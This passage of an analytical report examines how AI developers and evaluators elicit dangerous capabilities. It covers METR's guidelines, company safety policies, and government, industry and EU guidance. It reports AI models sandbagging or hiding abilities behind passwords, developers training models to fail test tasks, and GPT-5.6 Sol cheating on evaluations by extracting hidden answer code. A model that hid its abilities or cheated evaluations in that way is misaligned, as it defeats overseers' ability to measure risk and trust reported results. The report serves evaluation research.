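State-of-the-art elicitation effort would go well beyond a novice's, since a novice won't assemble a training set and fine-tune a model. If the model still fails, the inability argument is stronger and covers novices with a margin. If it succeeds, the result is ambiguous. Perhaps only an expert could have got that performance out of the model. If so, the developer may be adding safeguards against a risk that novices don't yet pose. For a severe risk, this seems better than adding too few safeguards, especially since a technique that takes expertise this year may be built into a product next year.

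An evaluator would struggle to match a state's budget of several million dollars and months of specialist work, and couldn't match its secret data at all. State-of-the-art elicitation uses the best methods the evaluator knows of, but a state may have better ones. A team could therefore meet the most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues propose and still have underelicited the model by their own definition.

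The template also has a gap at the top of its scale. It defines "uplift" as raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier, but there is no tier above a well-resourced state, so no model could uplift one under this definition. Such a state would instead gain the ability to carry out more attacks, or to do so more cheaply. Goemans and colleagues recognise that their framework needs to cover the volume of attacks as well as their sophistication, and leave this to future research.

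These differences create a problem for the last step of the example argument, which goes from "the model can't help a non-expert" to "it is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere". That step is plausible if the testers made a strong effort to elicit the model's capabilities, but it fails if they made only the effort a non-expert would, because a state would get more out of the same model. A developer can test only the easiest attack, or make only the effort the least skilled attacker would make, but if it does both, it can't draw a conclusion about states.

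### How large a margin?

If nobody can match the strongest attackers, the inability argument depends on the model being far below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this distance with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can manage only a simplified exercise, with most of the obstacles removed, is further from a real cyberattack than one that fails at the last step, even though both score zero on the hardest task.

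The margin has been hard to quantify. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. The company dropped both figures in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods may go out of date, and the science isn't mature enough to say exactly how large the buffer should be.

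The old sixfold scaling buffer may not have been generous anyway. If a test missed gains equivalent to the five- to twentyfold increase that Davidson and colleagues estimate, those gains would have used up most of the buffer at the low end of the range and far exceeded it at the high end.

With the October 2024 update, Anthropic also reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, in a review reproduced in the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). Its examples were chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N sampling, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial underelicitation was low and said it had begun tracking such gaps. But the missing techniques are among the first a competent attacker would try, so their absence is a reason to want evidence of what the testers did as well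 as a policy on what they should do.

### What companies promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025 and no longer applies, was unusually explicit. It required researchers to demonstrate that, with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers", they could not elicit sufficiently useful results from a model. They had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or use jailbreaks, and so test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. They also had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals.

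Under that version, six months' worth of new elicitation methods was also enough to trigger a fresh assessment, even of an existing model. The burden of proof was on Anthropic, which would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. So weak elicitation evidence, if the company recognised it as weak, was supposed to lead to stronger safeguards.

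The policy's main text no longer has any of this. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4 (8 July), has no separate requirement on elicitation. Anthropic now promises regular Risk Reports that present the evaluations and their results and discuss whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. It also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. Anthropic may well be doing the same elicitation work as before, or more, but outsiders can no longer check a Risk Report against a written standard for that work.

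OpenAI's framework, which aims for the high end of what attackers could manage, also provides for two kinds of testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes "Scalable Evaluations" as cheap and "Deep Dives" as more rigorous and less frequent. This is a sensible way to spend limited effort, provided that important claims that a model lacks a capability don't rest on Scalable Evaluations alone. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists sandbagging among the areas of possible severe harm for which the company is still developing its elicitation techniques.

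Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) aims to identify the capability levels at which models could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. An argument under this framework that a model lacks a capability must therefore be about the model without those mitigations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies address capability elicitation: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. As Anthropic's inclusion illustrates, this count depends on which version of a policy one reads.

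None of the three companies gives a budget, a number of attempts or a stopping rule that an outsider could check. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which some developers have signed, sets an external standard.

### Which inability claims remain?

Developers have stopped claiming that their models lack some capabilities. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In August 2026, it reported preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and in September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did.

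Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, the question becomes whether the safeguards work, and the developer no longer needs to prove that it tried hard enough to find the ability. Elicitation evidence still matters for thresholds the developer says the model hasn't reached.

One such claim is that no GPT-5.6 model reaches "High" in AI self-improvement. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was a threshold in its policy at the time. It said that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

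Two weeks later the rewritten policy took effect. The current threshold is much higher. Models would have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress would have to speed up to roughly twice its previous rate, for reasons that plausibly involve automated research. A claim about the pace of progress relies less on proxy tasks, since Anthropic's staff use the models on real research every day. The staff have a strong incentive to get good work out of the models, so their use may elicit capabilities better than most tests do. However, this evidence arrives only after people have put the model to use.

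Anthropic has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one is helping people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapons. Anthropic no longer argues that its models lack this capability, and it keeps the corresponding protections in place. It still argues that Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

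This claim is hard to support because the policy defines the threshold by what a well-resourced team could do with the model, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from the world's top programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. To match such a team, testers need people who know the science very well and have months to work with the model. If they only give the model a set of exam questions with a good prompt, a very high score would count against the claim that it lacks the capability, but a low score would be far from enough to establish it.

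## What do METR's elicitation guidelines ask evaluators to do?

METR's March 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to do some basic elicitation on a model, examine its remaining failures, and judge which of them a little more effort would remove. The final score should then reflect what the model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, even though nobody has carried it out. Evaluators need this estimate because they usually can't spend months improving a model to find out what it could do.

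METR wrote the guidelines for autonomous agents, but most of the steps would suit any test with separate development and test sets. One purpose is to make it harder for a developer to game the test by adjusting a model to fail certain tasks while keeping the underlying abilities. METR acknowledges in the accompanying example protocol that if a developer trains a model to fail the exact tasks in the test set, elicitation on other tasks won't undo that training.

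### Basic elicitation

The evaluator starts by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. At a minimum, the scaffold has to let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands and read the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. METR supplied some simple agents and expected AI companies to have much better ones.

METR also suggests a quick check on this work, which is to confirm that a new model isn't noticeably worse than its predecessors at following instructions, using the right format for its tools or making a reasonable attempt at the goal. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator should use whichever scores highest. The evaluator can either test them all or test a few and explain why those should do best.

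An experiment on GPT-4 supports putting fine-tuning first. METR (2024) ran several versions of the model on 195 tasks with the same simple scaffold. The raw pretrained model succeeded about 5% of the time, and the fine-tuned version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded about 30% of the time. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so more effort might have narrowed the gap. The scaffold also affected performance, as two open-source options, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

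### Which failures count as spurious?

Next, the evaluator runs the model on the development set and sorts its failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Category | Meaning | METR's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | The agent refuses on ethical grounds, or submits an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left |
| Real | No obvious fix exists, and more elicitation may not help | The agent reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept, or struggles to use information from earlier in its context |
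| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, or uses one tool too often |

METR calls a failure "real" if it is hard to fix, whether or not the task is beyond the model. The term is slightly misleading because it includes failures that a better scaffold would prevent, if that scaffold would take a lot of work to build.

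Failures caused by bugs always count as spurious, whether the bug is in the agent, the task or the computers that run it. For example, the scoring script may reject a correct answer, or a website may block the agent because it behaves like a bot.

Bad habits are harder to classify. METR considers one spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it accurately, and it keeps recurring, mostly in the same direction. Always assuming that a task should be easy would probably count as spurious. METR calls it a real failure when an agent misjudges how many tokens a plan will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, because there is no consistent bias to correct.

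METR's guidelines treat gaps in knowledge similarly. A failure is spurious if one sentence added to every prompt would help, such as a sentence giving today's date, but real if the agent lacks a hint that matters for only one task.

Two careful reviewers could read the same transcript and label it differently. METR lists giving up on a task with plenty of budget left as spurious, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff, and an agent can do both in the same run. METR also treats a browsing tool's failure to display part of one web page as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because adding special code for that page risks tailoring the agent to the task.

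### When to stop tuning

METR asks evaluators to work on the most important causes of failure, rerun the development set and repeat. Evaluators must eliminate spurious failures. For real failures, METR asks them to make a good-faith attempt at a fix, by training the model or improving the scaffold, and accepts that it may not work.

Evaluators can treat tradeoffs like spurious failures and correct them whenever they appear, including on the test set. Alternatively, they can make a reasonable effort to correct them on the development set, then count any that remain on the test set against the model.

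METR lets evaluators stop tuning once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure. Since that might never happen, they may also stop after addressing the top five causes if new types of failure keep emerging. This rule is more specific than Goemans and colleagues' criterion of diminishing returns, and it keeps the work manageable, but it may leave many failures unaddressed. When METR later classified 152 failed runs by GPT-4o, the five most common types of mistake accounted for about 74% of them, and another 12 types made up the rest.

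The test set comes next. The evaluator no longer tries to improve the agent's general ability, but does correct any spurious failures that appear, along with any other types that they decided during development to correct. There are three ways to do this:

- fix the problem and rerun the task;
- correct the mistake at the point where it happened and let the run continue;
- count the run as a success.

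METR accepts all three, although they can produce quite different scores.

### An example with 40 runs

Suppose an agent makes 40 runs on a test set and succeeds in 12. An engineer reads the other 28 transcripts and finds 8 spurious failures, 5 tradeoffs and 15 real failures. Suppose also that the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 55% or more.

| Treatment of the failures | Successes out of 40 | Score | Reaches 55%? |
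|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 12 | 30% | No |
| Rerun the spurious failures, and half succeed | 16 | 40% | No |
| Count spurious failures as successes | 20 | 50% | No |
| Rerun the spurious failures, half succeed, and count tradeoffs as successes | 21 | 52.5% | No |
| Count spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes | 25 | 62.5% | Yes |

The guidelines rule out the 30% score because it leaves the spurious failures uncorrected, but they permit the other four. An evaluator following METR's procedure could therefore report a score as low as 40% or as high as 62.5% from the same 40 transcripts, and only the highest score would trigger the safeguards.

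The evaluator has to choose how to treat tradeoffs during development, before seeing the test results, so they can't use those results to pick the option that keeps the model below 55%. An outsider would need a dated record to confirm when the choice was made. METR sets no similar deadline for choosing between reruns and automatic successes.

Counting every spurious failure as a success probably overstates the model's ability, since it assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong after the fix. Rerunning the task tests that assumption. Reruns still bias the score upwards, because failed runs get a second chance while lucky successes are not rerun, but overestimating ability is safer than underestimating it when arguing that a model lacks a capability.

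The score also depends on how failures are labelled. If spurious failures count as successes, the score is 50%, and relabelling two of the 15 real failures as spurious raises it to 55%. If the evaluator reruns spurious failures instead, and half of the reruns succeed, about a dozen failures would have to be relabelled to have the same effect. Reruns cost more, but they make the verdict much less sensitive to judgement calls.

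Scores are also subject to chance. If the 40 runs are independent, a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 55%, which only just reaches the threshold, so even this score doesn't clearly show that the model is below it. In its example protocol, METR asks evaluators who need to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, but whose interval includes the threshold, to run all the tasks again until the interval falls below it, with a statistical correction for stopping early, or else to treat the model as above the threshold.

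### What a reviewer checks

METR wants a third party to be able to confirm that the evaluator handled failures properly. Every run that counts as a failure should come with a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer then checks that it was a real failure or a tradeoff, and that at least one of these conditions holds:

- the failure did not appear on the development set;
- it was a real failure that the evaluators tried and failed to fix there;
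- it was a tradeoff that they fixed there, but the fix didn't carry over to the test set;
- it remained after they had addressed the five biggest sources of failure.

METR's wording is looser than this. Read literally, it means a failure passes if it is real or a tradeoff, or if it meets one of the four conditions. Requiring both makes more sense, because otherwise a spurious failure could pass merely because it was new on the test set, which contradicts the rest of the procedure.

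In METR's description, the reviewer looks at transcripts from the test set, but these can't show whether any of the four conditions is met. To tell whether a failure had appeared earlier or anyone had tried to fix it, the reviewer needs the development transcripts and some record of changes to the agent. In the 40-run example, a test transcript might show convincingly that the agent misunderstood a cipher, but not whether the team had seen the same misunderstanding on six development tasks and done nothing about it.

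Reading all this takes a lot of labour, though software can now do some of it.

### Red flags and declarations

Some problems are easier to see in the pattern of scores than in a transcript. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six runs of the same ten-point task. The average of 3.3 would hide this variation, which may arise because the instructions are ambiguous, the agent sometimes crashes, or a lucky guess can earn a high score.

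Success rates should also fall as tasks get harder, from near 100% on the easiest to near zero on the hardest. A low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. One of the invented agents in the example protocol succeeds on only 70% of tasks that take a person 4 to 15 minutes, but on 20% of tasks that take 64 to 256 hours. Its calculated horizon is 2.8 hours, and METR advises readers to assume this figure is misleading.

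Other red flags concern the evaluator's conduct. If the total score is significantly lower after the evaluator has excluded or repeated runs because of spurious failures, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean that the evaluator has tailored the agent to the development tasks, in which case a less heavily tuned agent may do better on the test set.

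Successes can be spurious too. A bug may give a wrong answer full marks, or the model may have memorised a solution during training. METR is more cautious about correcting these, because a developer could game the test by dismissing successes it didn't like. Evaluators may exclude a memorised task only if they have specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution. They should alter and rerun a task for other reasons only if the code has a clear bug or new attempts by people show that the task has become significantly easier.

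METR also recommends applying the whole procedure to a well-understood reference model, such as GPT-4 when the guidelines were written, and checking that it gets a reasonable score. This would expose a broken tool that held every model back, but not necessarily a problem that affected only the new model. METR intended to publish an expected score after a full trial run. Evaluators can optionally try the procedure on a model trained to hide its abilities.

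Finally, the evaluators write a report. They read every test run in which the agent fell short of the best possible score, explain why, and list any red flags and what they did about them. They also make two declarations:

1. They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and don't think another team could significantly beat their score on the test set.
2. They believe that any safety margin they have calculated is large enough, so that further elicitation, time or scaling won't take the model significantly beyond what they projected.

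In the declaration about easy improvements, evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce such a gain in that time.

Both declarations can turn out to be wrong, so they are more useful than a general assurance that the team worked hard. Ideally, METR would have another team try to beat the score, and would later compare the projections with what agents could do. If a developer's public statement is false, potential whistleblowers also have a specific claim to contradict.

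### A margin for elicitation not yet done

Evaluators who only correct the failures they find in transcripts can miss improvements that no particular failure suggests, such as a new technique that might improve the model's reasoning on every task. METR's example protocol therefore adds a safety margin. The evaluator measures the model's horizon, adjusts it upwards for possible further elicitation or scaling, and compares the adjusted figure with the threshold.

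The adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer has to allow for any fine-tuning outsiders might do. Before training a larger version, it has to allow for the effect of the extra computation. METR gives no formula but suggests measuring how the horizon grows with computation or elicitation effort.

Its best evidence at the time came from the same GPT-4 experiment. After OpenAI's fine-tuning had brought the success rate to about 30%, METR tried to raise it further. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, adjusted the prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best one. These changes raised the success rate to about 38%, but the eight-point gain wasn't statistically significant.

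If the evaluator in the 40-run example added an eight-point margin, the 40% score would become 48% and stay below the threshold, while the 50% score would become 58% and cross it. So the result would still depend on how the evaluator treats spurious failures. Adding the margin may also count some improvements twice, because counting a spurious failure as a success already allows for elicitation that nobody has done.

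Eight points would be a weak basis for a margin in any case. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, never trained the agent to imitate human demonstrations, and used tasks with little connection to dangerous capabilities. It expected substantial room for further improvement. However, METR had chosen the tasks partly to separate these particular agents, which could have exaggerated the gains. But OpenAI's retest of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a model can still have a large gap on some tasks after competent fine-tuning.

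METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. If a developer's team can't get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that others won't make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick by bad luck, and general progress with agents may later make such gains easy.

### How METR has used the guidelines since

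When METR published the guidelines, it had never run a full evaluation that followed them. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three categories were natural groupings or that failures in each would respond to elicitation as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

An evaluation of GPT-4o provided a partial test. METR asked trained annotators to identify the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and classified 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It then took 10 failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. It rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue, repeating this if the same kind of mistake recurred.

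Four of the 10 runs then succeeded. This supports the idea that some failures are easy to remove, but automatically counting such failures as successes would have credited the agent with all 10. In three of the six runs that still failed, the agent got stuck repeating much the same action. METR had picked a mistake that was easy to correct, so the 40% success rate may not apply to the other spurious failures. METR described its own elicitation as limited, and said only that it knew of no simple change that would take a few hours and substantially improve performance.

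METR doesn't appear to have revised the guidelines. METR's *Resources* describes the collection containing them as version 0.1, an early working draft. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, includes no new edition up to 16 November 2026.

METR uses a shorter version of the procedure in its routine work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold and correct spurious failures on a small development set. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, and afterwards check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR's description doesn't mention tradeoffs or the top five causes of failure, and the checks after the test focus more on false successes than on false failures.

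In January 2026, METR (2026) announced that it had moved to different evaluation software. On its older tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the previous setup, which apparently elicited slightly more from them. On the new set of tasks, their time horizons were nearly the same with either setup. METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, cheating was easy or the scoring had errors. Under the 2024 guidelines, if a fault like these made a capable agent fail, the failure would count as spurious.

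For its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main estimate and noted that looking for faults only among failures biases the correction upwards.

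The guidelines offer three ways to treat a spurious failure, and excluding the run isn't one of them. In the 40-run example, discarding the eight spurious failures would leave 12 successes in 32 runs, or 37.5%, which is lower than any score the guidelines permit. METR's approach is still easy to interpret, because METR published both estimates and explained why neither would change its conclusion.

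METR also tried other scaffolds on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's Codex did significantly worse than METR's usual scaffold, and a simple agent with automatic compaction seemed to do worse too. These comparisons were rough because METR couldn't run every scaffold on exactly the same tasks. However, compaction was one of the changes that later helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

METR relied partly on OpenAI for techniques it might not know about. OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and METR assumed this was true without verifying it. This assurance serves much the same purpose as the guidelines' declaration about easy improvements, but it comes from the developer. It also matters more when time is short. METR's evaluation took about two weeks in total. On 12 November, OpenAI reported a possible bug in the final version and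 suggested rerunning the tests, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

By June 2026, false successes had become a bigger problem than false failures. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. OpenAI had supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer restrictions. These could help with elicitation, but not with deciding how to score a run in which the model cheated.

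METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

As in the 40-run example, the result depends heavily on how the evaluator treats the disputed runs, and METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

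## What other guidelines exist, and what does following them prove?

Of the other main guidelines on elicitation, only the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has legal weight. Government institutes and an industry body wrote the rest, which are voluntary. Following any of these guidelines shows that an evaluator avoided some known mistakes, which is useful but far from proof that a model lacks a capability.

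### Guidance from government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote its elicitation protocol for its own staff. Techniques that worked on one model or task had often failed on others, and teams had found it hard to build on each other's results. Over two months, the institute's Science of Evaluations team standardised how everyone ran elicitation experiments.

The protocol is a checklist. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. They report results in a shared format and include techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't waste time on them. The checklist also covers prompt design, scaffold building and the correction of egregious failures. Researchers should exhaust the prompting techniques that might improve performance.

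The more creative parts of elicitation are hard to write down as rules, so AISI treats them as evolving norms and has a working group to coordinate them. That makes sense while the methods keep changing, but it gives a reviewer less to check. AISI's protocol doesn't bind anyone outside the institute, and an outsider would need internal records to tell whether a particular experiment followed it.

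AISI's published list of techniques includes prompts, tools, multiple candidate answers and scaffolds, but not fine-tuning. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. When the researchers hid the ability with a tougher method called circuit breaking, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered it. Because these models were made to hide an ability, the results may overstate what fine-tuning adds for an ordinary model. Still, a team could try every prompting technique it knows and miss an ability that fine-tuning would have revealed.

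The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its *Best Practice* for outside evaluators, particularly new ones, who run existing automated tests. *Best Practice* does not cover agent exercises, human uplift studies or expert assessments, which provide much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities, although many of its practices also suit agents.

The network's most specific advice on elicitation is to divide the test questions into three sets. With a benchmark of 100 questions, for example, an evaluator might use 4 to see how the model behaves, 72 to compare prompts and settings, and 24 for the final score. The sets must not overlap, and the evaluator shouldn't look at the third set while tuning. The network considers tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

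Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the prompt. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 24 questions, the best score will average about 69% by luck alone. An inflated score is the safer kind of error when the evaluator is arguing that the model lacks a capability. But luck can also lead the evaluator to keep a useless prompt, discard a good one, and then use the wrong prompt in the model's other tests.

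The split makes the final score less precise. A score of 50% on 24 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%, compared with 40% to 60% on all 100. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. It also recommends running each question several times, which averages out variation in the model's answers but doesn't broaden the sample of questions.

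The network wants evaluators to record every setting they tried, its effect and why they discarded it. They should also keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final testing. With these labels, a reviewer could check much of what METR's procedure requires, such as whether a failure had already appeared during development. Evaluators should also compare their early results with the developer's published scores, because a company hosting the model may run it with a shorter context or lower numerical precision. None of these practices establishes when an evaluator should stop tuning.

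### A budget for fair comparison

The network built on earlier work, most notably NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the initial draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they can't serve every purpose. In August 2026 it released a separate draft to help organisations design their own evaluations, as described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

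The January draft's term for elicitation is "performance optimisation", and it also covers agents. dcod.ch's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, describes one of the draft's examples, a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. A common limit lets evaluators compare agents fairly, because no agent can outperform the others just by using more computation.

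The example's limit of 500,000 tokens would be a poor basis for arguing that a model lacks a capability. AISI gave its cyber agents up to about a hundred times as many tokens (weighted tokens may count differently), and they solved some tasks only with budgets far above 500,000. An evaluator could therefore follow the example exactly and document everything, but still learn little about what a patient attacker could do.

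The network's document handles this conflict sensibly. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but whether they use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To argue that a model lacks a capability, they need to adapt the prompts and settings to that model.

### Guidance from the industry

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes emerging practice among its members, including how much elicitation is enough. Like Goemans and colleagues, the Forum suggests that elicitation should match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources.

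For sophisticated attackers, this means testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, possibly with extra fine-tuning on the dangerous capability. The Forum recommends working closely with the staff who handled the later stages of the model's training, because they probably know how to get good results from it. Evaluators should also distinguish between problems that are easy to fix, limitations that some attackers could overcome in some settings, and fundamental limits. These roughly correspond to METR's spurious failures, tradeoffs and real failures.

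It looks risky to estimate the gains from elicitation using previous assessments, which the Forum suggests may be possible when a model is only a small improvement on earlier ones. AISI found that models released from November 2025 gained more from large token budgets than older models did, so an estimate carried over from an older model would have been too low. The Forum recommends more extensive experiments for bigger jumps in capability, but an evaluator may not know how big the jump is until after doing them.

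The choice of attacker can also lower the standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers, and that their frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model. Evaluators who match only the attackers in such a framework may put in much less effort than a state would.

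Nobody has to follow the Forum's guidance, not even its members. The Forum says the guidance describes the field as a whole, not any one company's methods. A reviewer therefore can't treat it as a promise.

### What the EU's code requires

The EU's code is much closer to a promise, since Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must use techniques that minimise both underelicitation and deception, such as sandbagging, by the model during testing. The appendix's examples include changing the computation available at run time, adapting scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning the model and engineering prompts.

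Because these are examples, a signatory that doesn't fine-tune hasn't automatically broken the code. But it must keep a justification for the methods it uses and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. That justification could be hard to write if fine-tuning is known to work better for the capability being tested.

Whatever techniques they choose, signatories must meet two minimum requirements:

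- Their elicitation must match what the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario could do.
- The test must match the way they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools.

To work out the expected use, signatories have to consider the products they are planning. They also have to consider existing products built on similar models, if they know of them and can't rule out a similar use of their own model.

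The requirement about expected use would cover faults like the one in GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 test, which ran without retained reasoning and compaction. If a signatory left those features out of a cyber evaluation, the test wouldn't match how people use the model.

The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond "best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as the best available at the time. A developer therefore can't meet the state-of-the-art standard merely by doing what its competitors do.

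Goemans and colleagues reserve state-of-the-art elicitation for scenarios with the most sophisticated attackers, but the code, as written, requires it in every scenario, even one that involves a novice. If the scenario involves a state, a signatory has to match the state's elicitation abilities, which it can't fully observe. For the theft of model weights, the code describes one kind of attacker in detail, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Appendix 3.2 gives no such figures for misuse, and signatories write the risk scenarios themselves.

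Another appendix lists the resources that evaluation teams need: access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can find and fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, about twice as long as METR spent on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

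Even then, the safety margins that signatories set around their risk levels must account for underelicitation, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code doesn't specify how large the margins should be, and choosing a size is the same unsolved problem that led Anthropic to drop its sixfold buffer.

The code also has an exemption that could reward poor elicitation. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to one that has already passed a full assessment if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on a set of lightweight benchmarks. The new model is then exempt from some duties, including outside evaluation. If the signatory underelicits the new model on those benchmarks, it is more likely to qualify. Signatories must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement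 errors, but this helps only if they suspect an error.

### Legal effect and enforcement

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the EU's AI Act either way. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a developer that follows the code is complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in another way. As of July 2025, Meta had said it wouldn't sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support.

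This gives Appendix 3.2 indirect legal force. A signatory whose elicitation fell short of the appendix would have trouble using the code to show that it had met its duty to evaluate the model. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue for a different standard, but CSET thinks the code still indicates how much rigour regulators might expect.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can request information, seek access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

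Access to the model may be the most useful of these powers for assessing elicitation, because regulators, or experts working for them, could try a better scaffold and see whether the score rises. From documents alone, they can check only whether the developer did what it described.

The public can check much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for the Office, but they publish only summaries, and only if these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. Voluntary reporting hasn't supplied the missing detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 with STREAM, a reporting standard, and found that none gave full details of how the developer had elicited the model's capabilities.

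### How the guidelines compare

The table compares four of these guidelines. It leaves out NIST's draft, since the network's document builds on it.

| | AISI protocol | International network | Frontier Model Forum | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
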